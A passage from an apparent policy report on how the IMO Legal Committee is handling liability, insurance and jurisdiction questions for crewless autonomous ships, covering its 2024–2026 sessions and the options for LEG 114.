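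Strict liability for collisions would conflict with the 1910 convention's rule on accidental collisions, so governments could not introduce it through the MASS Code. They would have to amend that convention or agree on a new one, which could take decades. For example, governments adopted a convention on liability for hazardous cargoes in 1996 and revised it in 2010, but LISCR expects it to enter into force only in November 2027.

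Strict liability would have to come with compulsory insurance, since a right to compensation is worth little against a company with no money. In April 2026 the Legal Committee discussed a sunken ship whose insurance claims nobody could effectively enforce. It was concerned that some flag registries lacked the capacity to assess insurers properly. Such registries would probably also struggle to judge whether an insurer understood the risks of a crewless ship.

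### The Legal Committee's work

The Legal Committee has mostly adjusted its timetable to match the Maritime Safety Committee's. It approved its first road map for autonomous ships in 2024. IMO reported that in March 2025 the committee approved the joint working group's report and revised the road map to fit the safety committee's new dates. According to BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, the committee discussed liability and jurisdiction over remote centres that month and extended its target year to 2027.

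The Legal Committee's 2026 session, LEG 113, met in London from 13 to 17 April. The Maritime Safety Committee had changed its road map again and had invited the Legal Committee to review its own. The Legal Committee adopted a revised road map with minor updates. According to LISCR, one view was that autonomous ships must not weaken the legal link between a ship and its flag State, and that any future framework should remain based on UNCLOS.

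The Legal Committee rejected a proposal to set up a working group at its next session, LEG 114, because it considered this premature until the safety committee had made more progress on the Code. The safety committee adopted the Code a month later and invited the Legal Committee to take note of it, so that reason no longer applies. At LEG 114, the Legal Committee could start with a model agreement between flag and host States, which would not require a new treaty. The joint working group also left it to the Legal Committee to consider any effects of connectivity on liability. If a satellite company's failure cuts the link just before a collision, the company's contract may exclude almost all liability, and the victim would again have to show that someone else was at fault.
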